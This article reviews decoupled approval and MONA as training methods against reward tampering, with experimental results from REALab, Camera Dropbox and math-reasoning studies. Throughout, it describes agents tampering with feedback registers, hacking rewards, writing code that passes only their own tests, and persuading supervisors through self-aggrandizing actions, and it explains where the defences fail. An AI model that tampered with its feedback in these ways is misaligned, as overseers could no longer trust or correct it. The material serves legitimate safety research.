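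An importance-sampling correction fixes this by dividing each update by the probability of the query that produced it. Rarer queries then have a proportionally larger effect, so on average each action's estimate moves at the same rate whichever action the policy favors, as in the last row of the table. Every query must keep some minimum probability, because dividing by a probability near zero would make the updates enormous. DA-QL therefore continues to query random actions occasionally, even as it takes fewer of them. DA-PG needs no separate correction because the gradient of log π(k | s) already includes division by π(k | s).

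*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports a related surprise. An agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self, so that cooperating lowered its immediate reward but raised its reward in the next round. With a discount factor of 0, it should always have defected, yet Q-learning sometimes learned to cooperate. In both cases, a prediction based only on the feedback the algorithm was supposed to maximize would have been wrong about what it learned.

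Uesato and colleagues measured how much the correction matters by running each method 100 times in the two-action world, with random starting estimates. They counted the runs in which the agent's estimates favored the right action on more than 80% of steps.

| Method | Runs that favored the right action |
|---|---|
| DA-QL with the correction | 98% |
| DA-QL without the correction | 15% |
| Ordinary approval Q-learning | 0% |
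| DA-PG | 95% |
| Ordinary approval policy gradient | 0% |

Even in the remaining 2% of runs, DA-QL with the correction favored the right action more than half the time. DA-PG's failures came from very unfavorable starting points, where the agent explored too little to find the right action. Without the correction, DA-QL's outcome depended on its initial estimates. If they made corruption unlikely, it could still learn the right action, while ordinary approval learning from the same start went straight to tampering. Uncorrected decoupling may therefore be of some use when a system's designers have already made tampering hard to discover by chance.

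The two-action world was built to expose this problem, so Uesato and colleagues also tested DA-PG in 1,000 randomly generated CFMDPs, each with 10 states and 4 actions. They made the corruptions larger than the rewards. The approval came from an agent they had first trained without corruption, and a learner succeeded if its true return was more than 80% of that agent's. DA-PG succeeded in all 1,000 CFMDPs, while the ordinary approval policy gradient succeeded in 35%. On average, the ordinary method collected more corrupted approval and less true approval than DA-PG. Its successes suggest that chasing the offsets did not always take the agent far from the task.

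## What decoupled approval achieved and what it depends on

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval with neural networks in REALab, mainly on Unlock Door, a task with small apples in a large room and a large apple behind a locked door. Most agents trained for 8 hours, or about 100 million steps, and the standard reward learner trained for 24 hours. The results are averages over two training runs with different random seeds, measured over 5,000 episodes after learning had levelled off.

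The approval came from a neural network instead of a person. The non-embedded agent had learned from true rewards to estimate the total future reward from each action. When another agent requested approval for an action, the approval was this estimate minus the average for all the available actions. The approver ignored the registers, so it neither rewarded nor penalized tampering as such.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
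|---|---|---|
| Standard reward learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard reward learner, penalized for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| DA-QL without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| DA-QL | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| DA-PG | 6% | 13.7 |
| Non-embedded agent | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement over the standard agent came from switching to approval, before any decoupling. That improvement can't all be credited to myopia, because the approval agents also had much better information. They could consult a network that had already solved the task, while the standard agent had to work out from scattered rewards which actions led to apples.

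Comparing agents that differ only in decoupling shows its effect more clearly. For the policy gradient, decoupling cut tampering from 18% to 6%, the rate at which the non-embedded agent disturbed registers by accident. For Q-learning, decoupling alone cut tampering from 26% to 19%, and adding the importance-sampling correction lowered it to 12%. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between seeds, except for the standard agents, whose rates varied by 20 points. These reductions are therefore probably real, although two seeds are very few.

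The returns are less conclusive. DA-QL earned 2.4 more than ordinary approval Q-learning, but DA-PG's advantage over the ordinary policy gradient was only 0.3, and returns varied by up to 1 between seeds. A small gap makes sense, because the ordinary approval agents went back to collecting apples after throwing a register, so tampering lowered their returns only slightly on this task.

Uesato and colleagues suggest that DA-QL tampered more than DA-PG because the correction works less well with a neural network than with a table of stored values. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, reviewed the work in a personal capacity and thought the difference might just be noise. The 6-point gap is about twice the reported variation between seeds, which makes noise less likely but doesn't rule it out.

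Penalizing the agent for tampering that a trained detector recognized did not work, since the agent still tampered in 84% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues nevertheless recommend detectors as an addition to decoupled approval and as a check before deployment.

In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the avatar collects good objects and avoids bad ones. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes, but every approval agent, with or without decoupling, tampered in 3% or fewer, so this task can't show what decoupling adds. The approval agents probably tampered so rarely because their approver had learned to avoid tampering from a penalty based on the gap between true and observed reward. Without that penalty, both the approver and the agents that learned from it tampered often.

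### Approval has to be accurate

Decoupling protects the supervisor's judgment from corruption, but that judgment still has to be right. Shah argues that this is a fairly weak requirement. Suppose an assistant stores its user's satisfaction ratings in a file and asks whether it should rewrite the file. The user only has to see that this would not help the assistant do its job, and doesn't have to recognize it as tampering with feedback. In general, the supervisor must not reward tampering, but doesn't need to detect or penalize it.

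Unlock Door supports this argument, because the approver there only had to ignore the registers, but Seek-Avoid required more. Shah's requirement is easy to meet when tampering takes steps that the task doesn't need, as when an assistant rewrites a file, and harder to meet when the best way of doing the task also affects the feedback.

Decoupling also makes the supervisor's work harder, because the agent often does not take the action it asks about and the supervisor has to imagine what would have happened. In the comments on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's post about MONA, one of them recommended letting the supervisor of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, to prevent simple mistakes. With decoupling, there is no such result to see when the agent does not take the action.

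A reader of that post worried that training on a judge's opinion would produce actions that look good but achieve nothing. The reply gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. If the supervisor carelessly approves a click on the menu link, the agent should next go back, and the supervisor can approve that. The agent would be inefficient but not useless. This answer is reasonable for errors that a later step can undo.

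The approver in REALab also scored each action as though the agent would act optimally afterwards. An agent that is still learning may need different advice, such as to avoid a route that only an expert could complete. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that approval should ideally reflect what the agent will actually do next, but they think people may find it unnatural to revise their scores as the agent improves, which this would require.

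### Corruption must not favor the action asked about

The proofs assume that corruption adds the same amount to the score whatever the agent asked about. Uesato and colleagues describe *self-aggrandizing actions*, which violate this assumption by raising the score specifically for queries about themselves. An assistant might send a message that persuades its user that such messages are helpful. If the assistant then asks about a similar message, it gets a higher score, while its scores for other actions stay the same.

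A small change to the two-action example shows how much this matters. The calculation is an extension of the example and does not come from the paper. As before, the right action has a true approval of 1 and the corrupting action has a true approval of 0, but now taking the corrupting action adds 10 only to queries about the corrupting action. Let p be the probability that the policy chooses that action. The average observed approval is then

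- 1 for the right action, and
- 0 + 10p for the corrupting action.

Decoupled learning favors the right action only while 10p is less than 1, or p is below 0.1. Above that limit, the average update makes the corrupting action more common, until the agent tampers nearly all the time. An agent that starts by choosing at random has p = 0.5, so it would learn to tamper.

Decoupling still helps a little here, because an ordinary approval learner compares 10 with 1 no matter how rare tampering is. But decoupling needs something else to keep tampering rare at the start, and the limit on p falls as the corruption grows. If the corrupting action added 1,000 instead of 10, p would have to stay below 0.001.

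The agent can also cross the limit by chance. At p = 0.05, it both takes the corrupting action and asks about it on about one step in 400. The average update is still in the right direction, but one of these steps could push p above 0.1 if the learning rate is high.

Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee may hold, in which the agent's updates are aligned with high probability if it is unlikely enough to choose a self-aggrandizing action on any step. They offer this as a possible reason why decoupled approval worked in REALab, where their assumption does not strictly hold, but they leave the proof to future work.

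Other violations of the assumption are less harmful. Suppose tampering replaces every score with the maximum, as an assistant could do by rewriting its ratings file. The amount added depends on the query, because a low score rises further than a high one. But on steps with tampering, the agent sees the maximum whatever it asked about, so those steps favor no action on average. The scores on the other steps are correct. If tampering happens with probability p, the average difference between two actions' scores is 1 − p times the true difference, so the agent learns more slowly but still in the right direction.

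It is hard to say which kind of corruption is more typical when people give the feedback. Decoupling works well if a supervisor has become more generous in general, since every query then gets a similar bonus. If the agent has won the supervisor over to a particular way of working, the bonus varies between queries and decoupling is less effective. Agents that put their queries into words face another difficulty, because the supervisor has to read a query to judge it. A persuasive query can raise its own score even if the agent's other actions have no effect on the supervisor, and drawing the query separately doesn't prevent this.

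### Damage has to be reversible

REALab resets after every episode, which puts disturbed registers back in place. Shah objects that in many realistic cases nothing would undo the tampering, so the agent would keep receiving corrupt feedback and never learn the right policy. In the ratings example, the scores would stay at the maximum, so the agent could learn nothing from them.

An agent may tamper while exploring, but decoupled approval does not reinforce the tampering, so the agent doesn't make a habit of it. Shah thinks this is probably acceptable if each act does little harm and only many together would be serious. It doesn't help if a single act is unacceptable, such as rewriting the reward function's source code, because the damage is done before training can affect the agent's behavior.

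Decoupled approval lets an agent ask about an action without taking it, but the agent may still try the action before learning that the supervisor disapproves. The method draws queries and actions from essentially the same policy, so an agent is about as likely to try an untested action first as to ask about it first. Scoring every action in advance would be slower, but it would help here because, as Uesato and colleagues note, the agent could then refrain from acting if the score is too low.

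Shah also replies to the objection, arguing that deep reinforcement learning systems of the time learned mainly from experience, so they had to tamper by chance before training could discourage it or leave it alone. A much more capable system would reason about its actions beforehand, so it might never tamper if it had no incentive to.

This reply depends on the system's reasoning following the incentives that its training created. Farquhar and colleagues caution in their post that an agent's goals need not match its reward. Training could give an agent a goal that makes tampering attractive, even if no update rewarded it for tampering. Removing the incentive is useful because it removes one cause of tampering, but it does not guarantee that a system that reasons will leave its feedback alone.

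### Proof and cost at a larger scale

The convergence proof for DA-QL does not cover neural networks, in which an update for one situation also changes the agent's behavior in others. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether such updates could bring back a tampering incentive. The evidence for neural network agents comes mainly from Unlock Door.

Uesato and colleagues' experiments also used far more approval than people could supply. A person answering one query a second without a break would need more than three years to answer 100 million. They cite earlier methods that needed far less, learning the Atari game Bowling and simple 3D levels in Minecraft from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. But those methods did not use decoupling, so their results don't show how much feedback people would need to give on actions they never see.

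Broader actions would reduce the number of queries and make each one easier to judge. A person can more easily say whether a robot should go to the kitchen than whether it should turn one motor by two degrees. But broader actions would also make it easier to tamper in a single step, so the agent would rely more heavily on decoupling and its assumptions.

### Comparison with MONA

Like decoupled approval, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) uses short-sighted training and relies on the supervisor's foresight. But it does not sample a separate action for the supervisor to evaluate, so the supervisor scores the action the agent takes.

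Farquhar and colleagues write that decoupled approval is similar to their approach, MONA, but makes "stronger assumptions". The main one is probably query-independent corruption, since MONA has no equivalent assumption. But MONA can do without it only because it does not solve hacks that take a single action, including the tampering that decoupling addresses. In one of their experiments, a language model wrote tests and then code to pass them, and sometimes the code worked only for those tests.

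Farquhar and colleagues argue that such single-step hacks are usually easier to detect than plans spread over many steps, and that designers can make the steps small enough to judge. But making steps small conflicts with the reasons for using broad actions. Their argument is also not very reassuring in the case that concerned Uesato and colleagues, where one action is enough to corrupt the feedback.

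MONA does well on the problem it is meant for. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for neural-network agents, from data released with MONA, in a grid world where an agent can block a camera to score twice. An agent with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked its reward in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

As in REALab, the approval in these runs came from a source that already knew the right behavior. Farquhar and colleagues added noise to this approval in a simpler version of the experiment. With noisier approval, the agent itself had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon that gave good performance without hacking.

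Heath replaced the ideal approval with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict intended and hacked behavior. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The result shows that good approval is hard to replace with simple classifiers, at least with so little training, but it provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

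Farquhar and colleagues computed approval from simulated outcomes in the loan experiment, where multi-step hacking returned. They call this scheme conceptually related to decoupled approval, but it did not draw a separate query, so the experiment did not test decoupled approval itself.

MONA and decoupled approval share another limitation. An agent that learns only from a supervisor's judgment will not learn a strategy whose merits the supervisor cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which expert Go players at first took for a blunder, and consider it difficult, if not impossible, for MONA to produce such a move. They accept this limitation for future systems whose rewards nobody can fully trust, but do not recommend MONA for current ones.

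### Language models

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of decoupled approval on a language model. Some of the same researchers studied a related form of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), which compared training on final answers with training on individual steps of reasoning. The two approaches gave similar rates of wrong answers. But the best model trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers made a reasoning error in 12.4% of the problems it answered correctly, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained on judgments of steps. Using a reward model trained only on final answers closed much of that gap.

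One of their methods closely resembles approval, but it involved no tampering for decoupling to prevent. At each step, the language model proposed 96 possible next steps, a second model scored them, and the solution continued from the highest-scoring one, so most of the scored steps never became part of the final solution. The second model scored the proposals before any step was chosen, and nothing the language model wrote could change how its other proposals were scored.

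A direct test would need a model whose actions can affect the scores of its other proposals, such as a coding agent that can edit the program that grades it. The test would compare a decoupled agent with an otherwise identical one that asks for feedback on the action it takes.
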